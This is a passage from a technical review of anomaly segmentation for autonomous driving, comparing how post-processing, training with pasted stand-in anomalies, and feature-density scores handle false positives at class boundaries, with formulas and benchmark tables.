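The softmax and max logit baselines probably flag small and rare classes much more often than large ones. Suppose each method had the same false positive rate on Cityscapes as on Lost and Found and flagged every class equally often. For a typical class with as many false positives as false negatives, mIoU would then be about 46% for softmax, 52% for max logit and 70% for the full method. The measured values for softmax and max logit are far lower, which would happen if they flagged rare classes more often, because mIoU gives a rare class as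 much weight as road. The full method's measured mIoU is close to its estimate, as expected, since standardizing by class should even out how often each class is flagged.

### What happens to a small obstacle

An obstacle up to 8 pixels wide can lie entirely inside the boundary band. Whether suppression erases it depends on how the network labels it. The table shows three obstacles on a road that scores 0.2. The formula gives no value for a band pixel whose neighbours are all in the band, so we assume such a pixel keeps its old score.

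| Obstacle | Scores before | Scores after |
|---|---|---|
| A: labelled "person", uncertain in the middle | 2.0, 2.5, 3.0, 3.0, 2.5, 2.0 | 3.0 throughout |
| B: labelled "person", confident in the middle | 2.5, 1.0, 0.3, 0.3, 1.0, 2.5 | 0.3 throughout |
| C: labelled "road", touching the kerb | 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0 | 0.2 throughout |

Obstacle A still has high scores after the last round. Its two middle pixels have no neighbours outside the band in the first two rounds, so they keep their scores. When the band narrows to 4 pixels, they fall outside it, and the last two rounds copy their high scores outward. The same process copies the low scores in the middle of obstacle B outward and removes its ring.

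Obstacle C has no predicted boundary with the road, but it lies in the band along the kerb, so suppression replaces its score with that of the road beside it. The same obstacle would have kept its score in the middle of the lane.

Smoothing can cause even obstacle A to be missed. If it is a square 6 pixels wide, only one point of the smoothing grid can land on it at a time. The smoothed score of each of its pixels is then weighted 16% to its original score of 3.0 and 84% to the road's score, which gives about 0.65. A threshold of 0.8 would miss it. If the square is 16 pixels wide, nine grid points land on it when the grid is at its centre, and the smoothed score there is about 2.4.

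Jung and colleagues warn that smoothing might remove obstacles "as small as noises". They still report a rise in average precision (AP) on Lost and Found, but they don't break down the results by obstacle size, and larger obstacles count for more in AP because it is computed over pixels.

Results are much worse on RoadObstacle21, the small-obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan. *Random Walk on Pixel Manifolds for Anomaly Segmentation of Complex Driving Scenes* (Zeng and Tomite, 2024) lists standardized max logits with an AP of 3.4% and an FPR95 of 36.8% on that track, while maximum softmax probability had an AP of 15.7% and an FPR95 of 16.6%. On the anomaly track, where objects are larger, standardized max logits did better, with an AP of 46.8% and an FPR95 of 39.5%, against about 28% and 72% for maximum softmax probability.

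We would expect this pattern if smoothing erased small objects, but it could have other causes. The networks may differ, and many of the obstacle images were taken at night or in snow. A dark road may have lower max logits than the roads in Cityscapes, and standardizing with Cityscapes averages would then raise the anomaly score of the whole road surface.

### Mixing pixels that look alike

Dilated smoothing averages nearby pixels, while Zeng and Tomite average pixels with similar embeddings, wherever those pixels are. A pixel's embedding is the feature vector from which the network's last layer computes the pixel's logits.

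The paper's example is a boar on a gravel road. The network has learned mostly from smoother roads, so the embeddings of the gravel pixels are scattered and many of them look anomalous. But these embeddings still resemble one another, and some are close to those of ordinary road. Averaging similar embeddings should bring the gravel embeddings closer together and keep the boar's separate.

The method first measures the cosine similarity $W_{ij}$ between every two pixels $i$ and $j$, and then turns the similarities into weights that add up to one for each pixel:

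$$S_{ij} = \frac{\exp(W_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_{k \ne i}\exp(W_{ik}/\tau)}$$

A pixel gets no weight in its own average. With $\tau = 0.01$, a pixel with a similarity of 0.95 gets about 150 times the weight of one with 0.90, so only very similar pixels count. If $m^0$ holds the original embeddings, each step computes

$$m^{t+1} = \alpha S m^t + (1-\alpha)\,m^0$$

This is a random walk that moves to a similar pixel with probability $\alpha = 0.99$ and otherwise restarts. After 5 or 20 steps, depending on the dataset, the last layer computes new logits from the result, and the detector scores them as usual.

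An embedding map of 512 by 1,024 has 524,288 pixels, so the matrix $S$ would have about 275 billion entries. Zeng and Tomite therefore cut the map into 4 or 16 tiles and run a separate walk in each.

The method was tested on four detectors trained with stand-in anomalies. PEBAL and Balanced Energy classify pixels one by one, while Mask2Anomaly and RbA predict whole masks. Each table cell gives AP, then FPR95.

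| Detector | Lost and Found, before | Lost and Found, after | Road Anomaly, before | Road Anomaly, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBAL | 58.8% / 4.8% | 66.9% / 3.7% | 45.1% / 44.6% | 50.3% / 36.8% |
| Balanced Energy | 67.1% / 2.9% | 73.0% / 2.4% | 41.5% / 41.5% | 48.3% / 32.1% |
| Mask2Anomaly | 65.3% / 7.8% | 65.4% / 7.3% | 80.0% / 14.0% | 80.1% / 7.5% |
| RbA | 70.8% / 6.3% | 71.2% / 6.1% | 85.4% / 6.9% | 87.3% / 5.3% |

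Both measures improved in every case, and AP improved most for the two pixel-by-pixel detectors. On the component measures, RbA's gain on the obstacle track came mainly from cleaner detections. The average anomalous share of each flagged component rose from 58.8% to 72.5%, while sIoU, which measures how well the flagged areas match the real objects, rose only from 58.4% to 58.9%.

It is less clear that the method helps at boundaries. *RbA* (2023) describes the usual problem there as weak scores for both of the classes that meet. A kerb pixel with weak scores may resemble other kerb pixels more than pixels in the middle of the road. The walk would then average kerb pixels with each other and leave their logits low. Zeng and Tomite give no results for boundary pixels. In their plot of the boar image, the embeddings of some road pixels moved very close to those of the boar, and they explain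 that these pixels lie at the animal's edge. The plot is a two-dimensional projection of 450 pixels from one image, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

With four tiles and 20 steps, the walk also slowed RbA from 11.1 to 2.0 images per second and doubled its memory use.

### Newer ways to clean up a score map

Training detectors on stand-in anomalies did not eliminate boundary false positives. *Segmenting Objectiveness and Task-awareness Unknown Region for Autonomous Driving* (2025) shows example maps from one such detector, RPL, with many false positives along object boundaries. Several later methods add a clean-up step. For example, *Objectomaly* (2025) includes boundary-aware post-processing for a mask-based network.

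The simplest approach is to move the boundary. *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* widens its road mask by 10 pixels so that thin false alarms along the kerb become part of the road. A wider margin may also absorb small obstacles near the edge, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. The method then discards any flagged component smaller than 200 pixels, which would include a square obstacle 14 pixels wide. On a set of street videos, this size filter raised the average component $F_1$ from 2.9% to 23.0%, so most of the false components had been small fragments. On Lost and Found, $F_1$ fell from 49.1% to 48.9%.

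*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* uses a second classifier to check the gaps in the road mask. Its final step only raises the scores of confirmed anomalies, so false positives along boundaries elsewhere remain.

Another option is to average anomaly scores over whole segments. *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) uses SAM3, a general-purpose segmentation model, to divide the image into segments, and gives each segment its mean anomaly score. A high score at the edge of a parked car then has little effect on the car's score. *SAFe* also uses SAM3 to find road, sidewalk, terrain, vegetation and sky, and gives those regions the lowest score in the image.

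The table shows the effect on three detectors on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, with AP first and then FPR95.

| Detector | Original scores | After averaging | After both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNO | 81.8% / 1.3% | 88.7% / 2.7% | 89.1% / 1.1% |
| PixOOD | 40.6% / 8.9% | 66.5% / 13.0% | 73.1% / 5.2% |
| SAFe | 60.4% / 2.5% | 77.2% / 6.7% | 81.3% / 11.0% |

AP rose every time, but averaging alone made FPR95 worse for all three detectors. Delić and colleagues explain that averaging can spread a high score over an entire familiar segment. It can also hide an obstacle, such as a small box, if SAM3 puts it in the same segment as the road. The second step repaired FPR95 for UNO and PixOOD but made it even worse for SAFe. A possible reason is that SAM3 included some obstacles in the areas it recognized as road, which would give them the lowest score in the image.

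So SAFe's original scores might be the better choice, despite their lower AP, for a system that needs to detect the last few per cent of obstacle pixels. SAFe also takes 7.7 seconds per image, and the SAM3 refinement takes up three quarters of that time.

*Prompting Diffusion Models for Zero-Shot Instance Segmentation* (2026) instead feeds the score map to a diffusion model, which produces a cleaner mask. Starting from the same RbA results on Road Anomaly as Zeng and Tomite, the diffusion model cut FPR95 from 6.9% to 2.3%, while the random walk cut it to 5.3%. The diffusion model raised AP only from 85.4% to 85.8%, while the random walk raised it to 87.3%.

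All these methods treat a pixel as harmless because of its position or the segment it belongs to. *M2P-AD* (2026), a method for detecting anomalies in 3D data, instead checks whether a patch looks like a normal boundary, using stored features of boundary patches from normal examples. At test time, it takes the 20% of patches with the highest anomaly scores and measures the distance from each patch's features to the nearest stored features. The patch's final score is the smaller of this distance and its original score.

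In a street scene, a similar check might lower the score of an ordinary kerb without removing the detection of a box that touches it, because the box would not match any stored example of a kerb. But the check would need examples of many kinds of boundary, and a kerb with an unfamiliar shape could still cause a false alarm.

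## Can training with stand-in anomalies teach the difference?

Training a network on stand-in anomalies can remove more false positives than cleaning up its scores afterwards. On the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation images, one method trained this way cut FPR95 from about 40% to under 5%. But the main studies don't report errors at class boundaries separately, and a network may learn to recognize the stand-ins by their style or their pasted edges.

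### Why the labels could help at boundaries

Outlier exposure trains the network to give high anomaly scores to objects from another dataset, in the hope that it will also give high scores to unknown objects that were not in its training data.

Training with stand-in anomalies removes the conflict between labels at a kerb. Road and pavement both count as "known", so the ideal probability of "unknown" there is zero, even if each class stays at 50%.

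Bevandić, Šegvić and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminative out-of-distribution detection for semantic segmentation*, trained a separate network only to distinguish known pixels from unknown ones. They treated every pixel in driving datasets as known and every pixel in ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs, as unknown. Cars appear in almost every driving image, but also in about one in 100 ImageNet photographs. They expected the network to learn that cars are usually known if it saw known and unknown pixels equally often.

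A network could solve much of this task by recognizing the kind of scene, without learning to find one strange object in a street. Many later methods paste the stand-ins into street images instead. If $m$ is 1 on the pasted object and 0 elsewhere, the training image is

$$x = (1-m)\,x_{\text{street}} + m\,x_{\text{object}}$$

The network then sees ordinary kerbs labelled "known" in the same image as, say, a laptop labelled "unknown".

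### Training for high entropy

Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk, in *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, keep the 19 street classes and train the network to be uncertain about stand-ins. Their loss has two parts, weighted by $\lambda$:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{street}}\left[-\log p_y\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{stand-in}}\left[-\frac{1}{19}\sum_{k}\log p_k\right]$$

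The first part of the loss is the usual cross-entropy. The second is lowest, at 2.94, when all 19 classes have the same probability, which is also when entropy is highest. If the network labels a stand-in "person" with 99% probability and the other classes share the remaining 1% equally, the second part is 7.1. If two classes split the 99% equally, it is still 6.7. The loss therefore pushes unknown objects away from the two-way split typical of a kerb, and a threshold on entropy could then separate them from kerbs.

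The stand-ins were whole photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with outlined objects. Excluding images that showed Cityscapes classes left 46,751. The network trained on the 2,975 Cityscapes training images for four passes, with 297 of the COCO photographs added to each pass and $\lambda$ set to 0.9.

On the Lost and Found test images, the median entropy of unknown pixels, scaled from 0 to 1, rose from 0.29 to 0.59. For comparison, a pixel whose probability is split evenly between two classes has an entropy of 0.24. FPR95 fell from 35% to 9%, and the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 46% to 76%.

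That test scores only the road and the obstacles on it. On the Fishyscapes version, which also scores the rest of the scene, the same training raised AP from 10.4% to 41.3% but lowered FPR95 only from 40.3% to 37.7%. These figures come from Tian, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes*. The two tests use different images, but the contrast suggests that there were still many false positives away from the road. Tian and colleagues show examples in which the retrained network gave high scores to trees and bushes. They suggest that maximizing uncertainty on stand-ins can also make a network less certain about all the known classes.

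### A second classifier for false segments

Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk expected some of these false positives and added a second classifier, which they call a meta classifier, to remove them:

1. Flag every pixel whose scaled entropy is above a threshold, and group touching pixels into segments.
2. Describe each segment with 83 numbers, including the mean and variance of its entropy, its size, its position and the predicted classes around it.
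3. Use logistic regression, a simple linear model, to predict whether the segment overlaps a real unknown object.
4. Discard the segment if the model predicts that it doesn't.

Some of the 83 numbers compare a segment's interior with its outline, which could help the classifier reject class boundaries. A strip two pixels wide has no interior pixels, while a square 40 pixels wide has about nine for every pixel on its outline. After the retraining, though, entropy was the most influential input.

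The table shows the errors on Lost and Found at a threshold of 0.3. An object counts as found if at least one of its pixels is flagged.

| Network | False segments | Missed objects |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7,349 | 218 |
| Retrained | 8,068 | 191 |
| Original, with second classifier | 412 | 302 |
| Retrained, with second classifier | 290 | 308 |

At this threshold, retraining alone produced more false segments, but at stricter thresholds it improved the trade-off between false segments and missed objects. The retrained network produced 327 false segments and missed 613 objects at a threshold of 0.6, while the original produced 809 and missed 662 at 0.5.

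Most of the reduction in false segments came from the second classifier, which worked nearly as well on the original network. The classifier also discarded real detections, so the retrained network missed 308 objects instead of 191.

The second classifier learned from labelled examples of real obstacles, an advantage that a car would not have. For each segment, the researchers trained it on all the other segments from Lost and Found. Some of those may have shown the same obstacle from another distance, because the images come from video sequences.

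### PEBAL and the option to abstain

Tian and colleagues' method, pixel-wise energy-biased abstention learning (PEBAL), adds a 20th class that the network can assign to a pixel when none of the other 19 fits. Training images for this class are made by pasting COCO objects into Cityscapes images. Fine-tuning changes only the last block of the network.

On a familiar pixel with annotated class $y$, the abstention loss is

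$$\ell = -\log\left(p_y + \frac{p_{\text{abstain}}}{a}\right)$$

The formula in the paper uses logits, but the logarithm would be undefined if their sum were negative, so we use probabilities. The penalty $a$ determines the loss for abstaining. If the network puts all its probability on the abstention class, the loss is $\log a$.

Earlier abstention methods used one fixed penalty. PEBAL instead sets each pixel's penalty to $a = E^2$, where $E$ is the pixel's energy. The energy is a smoothed version of the negative max logit, calculated from the 19 known classes.

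A separate energy loss pushes familiar pixels below −12 and stand-ins above −6:

$$\ell_{\text{known}} = \max(0,\,E+12)^2 \qquad \ell_{\text{stand-in}} = \max(0,\,-6-E)^2$$

At those two limits, the penalty is 144 for a familiar pixel and 36 for a stand-in, so abstaining is penalized less on the stand-in. At test time, PEBAL blurs the energy slightly and uses it as the anomaly score.

### Which part acts on a kerb?

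The model is unlikely to assign kerb pixels to the abstention class. If the labels at a kerb are split evenly between road and pavement, giving some probability to abstention lowers the average loss only when the penalty $a$ is less than 2. When the energy is near its target of −12, $a$ is far above 2.

The energy loss acts on kerbs more directly. In the earlier interpolation example, the logits halfway between road and pavement were 5 and 5, which gives an energy of −5.7. That is above −6, so the pixel looks like a stand-in. Its energy loss is about 40, compared with 4 for the road pixel, which has logits of 10 and 0.

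The network can remove the penalty at the kerb by raising both logits to about 11.3, without having to separate road from pavement. An energy score can therefore become low at a kerb while entropy stays high, although fine-tuning only the last block may limit how far the network can raise the logits.

PEBAL also has smoothness and sparsity terms:

$$\ell_{\text{reg}} = \sum_i \left(\beta_1\,|E_i - E_{N(i)}| + \beta_2\,|E_i|\right)$$

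$N(i)$ is the set of the pixel's horizontal and vertical neighbours. The smoothness term penalises sudden changes in energy, so it should flatten a thin ridge along a kerb, but it also penalises the edge of a real anomaly. With $\beta_1$ at 0.0005, it adds only about 0.004 for the whole crossing in our example, while the energy loss, weighted at 0.1, adds about 4 at the midpoint alone.

The sparsity term is meant to keep anomalies rare, but as written it penalises a familiar pixel at −12 more than an anomalous one at −6, which pushes familiar pixels in the wrong direction. Its weight is only 0.000003, so the effect is probably negligible.

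Tian and colleagues tested the components on Lost and Found.

| Training | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class with entropy maximization | 69.0% | 8.0% |
| Energy loss only | 70.2% | 8.9% |
| Abstention with a fixed penalty | 72.7% | 3.8% |
| Abstention with the energy-based penalty | 77.2% | 1.2% |
| The same, with smoothness and sparsity | 78.3% | 0.8% |

Combining abstention with energy accounts for most of the improvement, and the smoothness and sparsity terms add little. But this test scores only the road area, so it can't show what each part does at the boundaries of buildings, trees and cars. However, PEBAL reached an FPR95 of 4.8% on the fully labelled Fishyscapes validation images, which would be hard to achieve if it still flagged large areas around ordinary boundaries.

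### Leaving the original network unchanged

Retraining can make a network worse at labeling ordinary classes. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Residual Pattern Learning for Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, found that mean intersection over union on the Cityscapes test images fell by 1.27 points with PEBAL and by 0.95 with entropy maximization. Tian and colleagues had reported a loss of 0.2 to 0.7 points for PEBAL on two networks. The loss can be larger for a weaker network such as DualGCN, whose accuracy fell from 80% to 76% with entropy maximization.

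Residual pattern learning avoids this loss by freezing the segmentation network. A small added module calculates a correction from the network's internal features. The frozen final layers then run twice, once on the original features to produce the labels and once on the corrected features to produce an energy score.

The module learns to reproduce the frozen network's label and entropy on familiar pixels. If the frozen network gives road and pavement similar probabilities at a kerb, the module learns to preserve that uncertainty. It also learns to raise the energy to at least zero on stand-ins. The loss does not explicitly require low energy on familiar pixels, because the label and entropy depend only on differences between logits.

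This may explain the false positives that other researchers have shown along object boundaries in this method's output. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their training does not reduce the original network's uncertainty on familiar pixels. They also describe false positives in uncertain regions as a side effect of all such detectors.

At a fixed threshold, the module wrongly flagged an average of 4,361 of the about 1.8 million pixels in each Cityscapes validation image. Tripling the weight on the stand-in anomalies raised this to 19,837.

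Liu and colleagues reduced the number to 1,949 with contrastive learning, which pulls the features of familiar pixels together and pushes them away from those of stand-ins. Their method uses both pasted objects and complete COCO photographs, so the training images also include surroundings other than city streets. On Road Anomaly, it lowered FPR95 from 30.7% to 17.7%.

### Comparing known and stand-in features

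Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that earlier methods confuse tail classes with unknown objects because both produce uncertainty over the known classes. Their score does not depend on those classes. It compares how common a pixel's feature vector $x$ is among unknown and known pixels:

$$LR(x) = \frac{p(x \mid \text{unknown})}{p(x \mid \text{known})}$$

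Kerbs are common in street images, so their features should give a low ratio whether the pixel is road or pavement.

Estimating the two densities would be difficult, but a classifier that separates known pixels from stand-ins gives the ratio directly. By Bayes' rule, if both groups are equally common,

$$LR(x) = \frac{P(\text{unknown} \mid x)}{P(\text{known} \mid x)}$$

A probability of 90% for "unknown" therefore gives a ratio of 9. If one group is more common, every ratio changes by the same factor, so the ranking of pixels stays the same.

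An ordinary classifier can give extreme ratios for features it has rarely seen, such as those of a tail class. Hölle and colleagues instead train an evidential classifier, which outputs an amount of evidence for each answer. They add one to both amounts before dividing. With evidence of 3 for "unknown" and 0.1 for "known", the ratio is 3.6 instead of 30. When there is almost no evidence for either answer, the ratio stays near 1.

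Both classifiers in their comparison use features from a frozen DINOv2 encoder and are trained on COCO objects pasted into Cityscapes images. Each cell gives AP, then FPR95.

| Test set | Ordinary classifier | Evidential classifier |
|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly21 | 92.6% / 7.7% | 94.2% / 5.8% |
| RoadObstacle21 | 86.6% / 0.5% | 91.1% / 0.2% |
| LostAndFound-NoKnown | 73.7% / 6.6% | 80.9% / 1.2% |
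| Road Anomaly | 91.3% / 5.9% | 93.0% / 4.8% |
| Fishyscapes Static | 92.9% / 1.2% | 95.4% / 0.5% |
| Average | 87.4% / 4.4% | 90.9% / 2.5% |

The evidential classifier did better on every set. But more than half of the total reduction in FPR95 came from LostAndFound-NoKnown, which scores only the road and its obstacles. Road is one of the most common classes, so fewer false alarms on trains or bicycles can't explain that gain. Hölle and colleagues point out that the boxes and pallets in that dataset differ from COCO objects, which supports their other argument, that the classifier should allow for imperfect stand-ins. They report results by dataset rather than by class, which doesn't directly test the claim about tail classes.

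Much of the performance also seems to come from DINOv2, since the ordinary classifier was already strong. On Road Anomaly, that classifier's FPR95 was 5.9%, compared with 17.7% for residual pattern learning on an older network.

Hölle and colleagues describe their average FPR95 of 2.5% as the lowest among leading methods, but the averages cover different datasets. Their table lists an average of 3.5% for UNO, another detector, although UNO's four listed values average 2.4%. On those four sets, their evidential classifier averages 2.8%. UNO had more varied training data, so its lower average doesn't show that its approach is better. The five sets also leave out Fishyscapes Lost and Found, where small real obstacles appear in fully labelled scenes.

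Another test shows a possible drawback of this caution. On Fishyscapes Static, Hölle and colleagues measured how far each feature vector was from the nearest average for a known class. The evidential classifier gave lower probabilities of "unknown" than the ordinary one to vectors far from every average. This prevents confident false alarms on unusual pixels from known classes, but a new object's features may also be far from every average. The object can still be detected if its ratio stays near 1 and most pixels from known classes have much lower ratios.

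### What a pasted object can teach by accident

An object pasted into a training image differs from its surroundings in more than its class. It was photographed with a different camera, may be lit differently and often has an unnaturally sharp edge. A network can lower its training loss by detecting any of these differences, but a real box on the road has none of them.

Zhang, Sakmann and colleagues tested the effect of style in *Anomaly-Aware Semantic Segmentation via Style-Aligned OoD Augmentation*. They used an image generator to give COCO objects the look of Cityscapes before pasting them in. On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, this raised AP by 15.6 to 21.3 points and lowered FPR95 by 2.7 to 3.5 points, depending on the anomaly score used. With the energy score, AP rose from 52.3% to 69.9%. Style was probably a substantial shortcut, although the generator also redraws the object and may change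 more than its style.

Matching the style of a pasted object doesn't necessarily hide its edge. Evidence that edges matter comes mainly from other tasks. *Learning to Segment via Cut-and-Paste*, a 2018 paper on learning object outlines, found that performance dropped significantly when the pasting mask had a lower resolution than the images, and attributes this to sampling artefacts. *DeePaste* (2021) cites a study in which blurring the edges of pasted objects significantly improved results on real images. *DeePaste* itself uses a second network to fill in a narrow gap around each object.

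Results for anomaly detectors are consistent with such a shortcut but don't prove it. On the hidden Fishyscapes tests, FPR95 was about four times as high with real objects as with pasted ones, both for PEBAL (7.6% against 1.7%) and for residual pattern learning (2.3% against 0.5%). For mutual information from dropout, which uses no stand-ins, the ratio was about two and a half. The real scenes look less like Cityscapes, which could explain part of the gap. Both methods trained with stand-ins still do well on real objects, so they must have learned more than how to spot pasting.

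Zhang and colleagues also designed a score for boundaries, the highest logit minus the lowest, where a smaller difference is more anomalous. Suppose a kerb pixel and an unknown object both have a highest logit of 5. If the lowest logit is −6 at the kerb and 0 on the object, the differences are 11 and 5, so only the object looks anomalous. After training with stand-ins, this score had a lower FPR95 than max logit (5.7% compared with 9.4%) but also a slightly lower AP (66.3% compared with 67.4%). The lower FPR95 fits the explanation about boundaries, although the paper doesn't measure boundary pixels separately.

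### How much variety do stand-ins need?

No collection of stand-ins can include everything that might be on a road. *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes* (2021) calls this the approach's biggest shortcoming, because a network may not generalize from its stand-ins to all anomalies.

A poor choice of stand-ins can make detection worse. Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk first used the void regions of Cityscapes as stand-ins. The network got better at finding similar regions in other Cityscapes images, but on Lost and Found the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 46% to 17%. Entropy rose on many familiar pixels as well as on the obstacles.

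COCO objects can work as stand-ins even when they all come from one class. Tian and colleagues trained PEBAL with a single randomly chosen COCO class and repeated the test six times. On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, average AP was 53.6% and FPR95 was 7.0%, compared with 58.8% and 4.8% with all 80 classes. Objects rarely found on roads, such as dining tables, were also useful stand-ins.

Unfamiliar surroundings caused larger problems. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, PEBAL had an AP of only 5.0% on RoadObstacle21, below the 15.7% that maximum softmax probability had reached in the benchmark's original tests. *Improving Anomaly Segmentation with Multi-Granularity Cross-Domain Alignment* (2023) points out that training images mostly show city streets, while the test sets also include suburbs, plains and wilderness. Its training method is meant to make the features from different kinds of scene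 more similar.

More street images can also help. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their module on two driving datasets with more varied scenes, FPR95 on RoadAnomaly21 fell from 11.7% to 6.2%. On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, where the streets already resemble those in Cityscapes, FPR95 stayed at about 2.2%.

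## Can a score measure unfamiliarity instead of indecision?

A score can measure unfamiliarity, without stand-in anomalies, by comparing the network's internal features for a pixel with those from the training images. On some benchmarks this works far better than softmax entropy. But a street in an unfamiliar style also has unusual features, and a pixel that mixes two classes may too. Evidential networks are designed to estimate unfamiliarity from their output instead, but their training doesn't guarantee a high score on an unknown object.

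### One score for each kind of uncertainty

Softmax entropy is high when the network spreads probability across several known classes. Embedding density measures how common a pixel's feature vector is among the training features. An ordinary kerb should have high entropy because its class is ambiguous, and high density because the training images contain many kerbs. An unknown object, such as a sheep that the network labels "person" with high probability, should have low entropy and low density. A detector that used only density would then flag the sheep and ignore the kerb. Unlike mutual information, density needs only one prediction per pixel.

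This works only if the network's features preserve the difference between a sheep and a person. Training rewards features that separate the 19 classes, so the network may discard everything else and give both the same features. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, describe this problem, known as feature collapse, and explain that it makes detection from those features impossible. One remedy limits how much the network $f$ can shrink or stretch the distance between two inputs:

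$$L_1\,\lVert x-x'\rVert \le \lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert \le L_2\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

The lower limit keeps different inputs apart, and the upper limit prevents a small change in the image from causing a large change in the features. However, Postels and colleagues found no strong correlation between the strength of this constraint and detection performance in their experiments. They suspect that the pixel-by-pixel distance between two images doesn't mean much.

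### Three ways to estimate density

The simplest method stores feature vectors from the training images and measures how far a new one is from its nearest neighbours. Galesso, Argus and Brox (2022), in *Far Away in the Deep Space*, keep 100,000 vectors and use the average distance to the closest three as the anomaly score:

$$s(z) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3} \lVert z - r_j\rVert$$

That sample is small compared with the about 22 million vectors that Blum and colleagues counted in the Cityscapes training images, with one vector for every 16 by 16 pixels. If the sample leaves out an unusual but familiar pattern, that pattern will look new.

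A Gaussian mixture replaces the stored vectors with one bell-shaped distribution per class, which has a mean $\mu_c$ and a covariance $\Sigma_c$. The density of a feature vector is

$$p(z) = \sum_c p(c)\,\mathcal{N}(z;\mu_c,\Sigma_c)$$

This takes little memory, but *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) argues that real features may not have this shape. The paper uses nearest neighbours to classify whole images as familiar or not.

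A normalizing flow can fit more complicated shapes. It is an invertible network $g$ that turns each feature vector $z$ into a vector $\eta$ of the same length. Training adjusts $g$ so that the training features become likely under

$$\log p(z) = \log \mathcal{N}(\eta;0,I) + \log\left|\det\frac{dg}{dz}\right|$$

The first term is the density of $\eta$ under a standard Gaussian, and the second corrects for how much $g$ stretches or compresses the space around $z$. The anomaly score is the negative log-likelihood, $-\log p(z)$.

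### How a kerb can look rare

A feature vector at a kerb often mixes road and pavement, and whether the mixture looks rare depends on the method.

Suppose a single feature averages 0 for road and 10 for pavement, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class, and the classes are equally common. A kerb pixel has a value of 5 and an unknown object has a value of −3. The kerb is five standard deviations from both averages, while the object is only three from the road average. A Gaussian mixture therefore gives the object a density about 1,500 times that of the kerb, so the kerb looks far more anomalous, although nearly every street has kerbs.

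Nearest neighbours can avoid this error, because a library with other kerb pixels has vectors near 5. A flow can also learn that values between the two classes are fairly common. But 19 classes form 171 pairs, and some, such as rider and train, may hardly ever touch in the training images. All three methods could score the boundary between two such classes as rare.

Galesso and colleagues describe segmentation features as prone to false positives at class boundaries, but they compare scores across all pixels together. The other density studies report their main results the same way, so these results don't show how much density falls at a boundary.

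Blum and colleagues' test of how well scores find pixels the network mislabelled gives indirect evidence. Nearest-neighbour density had an AP of 68.0%, almost the same as the 68.4% for softmax entropy on the same network. Many errors lie along object edges, so a score that ignored edges should have done worse. But the test images included fog and other difficult conditions, which can cause both errors and unusual features.

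### The Fishyscapes density results

In the original 2019 benchmark, Blum and colleagues tested nearest neighbours and three versions of a flow. The first version uses features from one layer of the segmentation network. The other two train a flow on each of several layers and subtract that layer's average score to make the layers comparable. One then takes a weighted average of the scores, with weights fitted to a few images that contain anomalies. The other takes the minimum, so it flags a pixel only if its features look rare in every layer. Each cell gives AP, then FPR95.

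| Test set | Nearest neighbours | Flow, one layer | Flow, weighted layers | Flow, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | 3.5% / 30.0% | 3.0% / 32.9% | 4.7% / 24.4% | 4.3% / 47.2% |
| Static | 44.0% / 20.2% | 40.9% / 21.3% | 57.2% / 13.4% | 62.1% / 17.4% |
| Web, March 2019 | 50.4% / 13.7% | 61.2% / 10.8% | 73.2% / 6.0% | 78.9% / 9.3% |
| Web, June 2019 | 36.5% / 33.1% | 30.4% / 34.6% | 40.4% / 26.5% | 41.9% / 47.1% |

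The minimum version had the highest AP of any method on Static, at 62.1%, but only 4.3% on Lost and Found. The rarity of anomalies in Lost and Found explains only part of the drop, since FPR95 also rose, from 17.4% to 47.2%. Blum and colleagues attribute the uneven results to these methods' sensitivity to visual appearance. A car park or an industrial building can look unlike anything in Cityscapes even when it contains only known classes.

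The two Web sets suggest that density was also partly detecting the unnatural look of pasted objects. Between March and June, Blum and colleagues improved the pasting, for example by matching colours and adding blur. AP for the minimum version fell from 78.9% to 41.9%, while AP for mutual information rose slightly. The objects also changed, so better pasting may not explain the whole fall.

In the table, only the flows that combine layers are better than nearest neighbours on every set, though Blum and colleagues draw that conclusion about flows in general. The single-layer flow had a lower AP than nearest neighbours on three of the four sets, so the number of layers may matter more than the method of estimating density.

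### Better features

Galesso and colleagues argue that nearest neighbours had done poorly on street scenes because of the features used. They compared convolutional networks with transformers, which use attention layers to combine information from across the image. For the transformers, they took the feature vectors from the last attention layer. The table shows one network of each kind, with AP first and then FPR95. The combined score is the sum of energy and distance, after both are rescaled to similar ranges.

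| Network and test set | Energy | Nearest-neighbour distance | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Road Anomaly | 28.6% / 63.0% | 27.8% / 54.7% | 33.6% / 42.1% |
| ResNet-50, StreetHazards | 23.9% / 19.3% | 15.3% / 25.9% | 25.1% / 14.3% |
| ViT-S, Road Anomaly | 56.4% / 34.5% | 79.5% / 19.8% | 79.8% / 18.2% |
| ViT-S, StreetHazards | 18.2% / 28.9% | 45.7% / 18.4% | 43.9% / 15.7% |

Distance had a lower AP than energy on both sets with the convolutional ResNet-50, but it was much better than energy on both measures with the transformer ViT-S. Across all four networks, the combined score was the best of the three in 14 of 16 comparisons, so energy and distance seem to detect partly different pixels.

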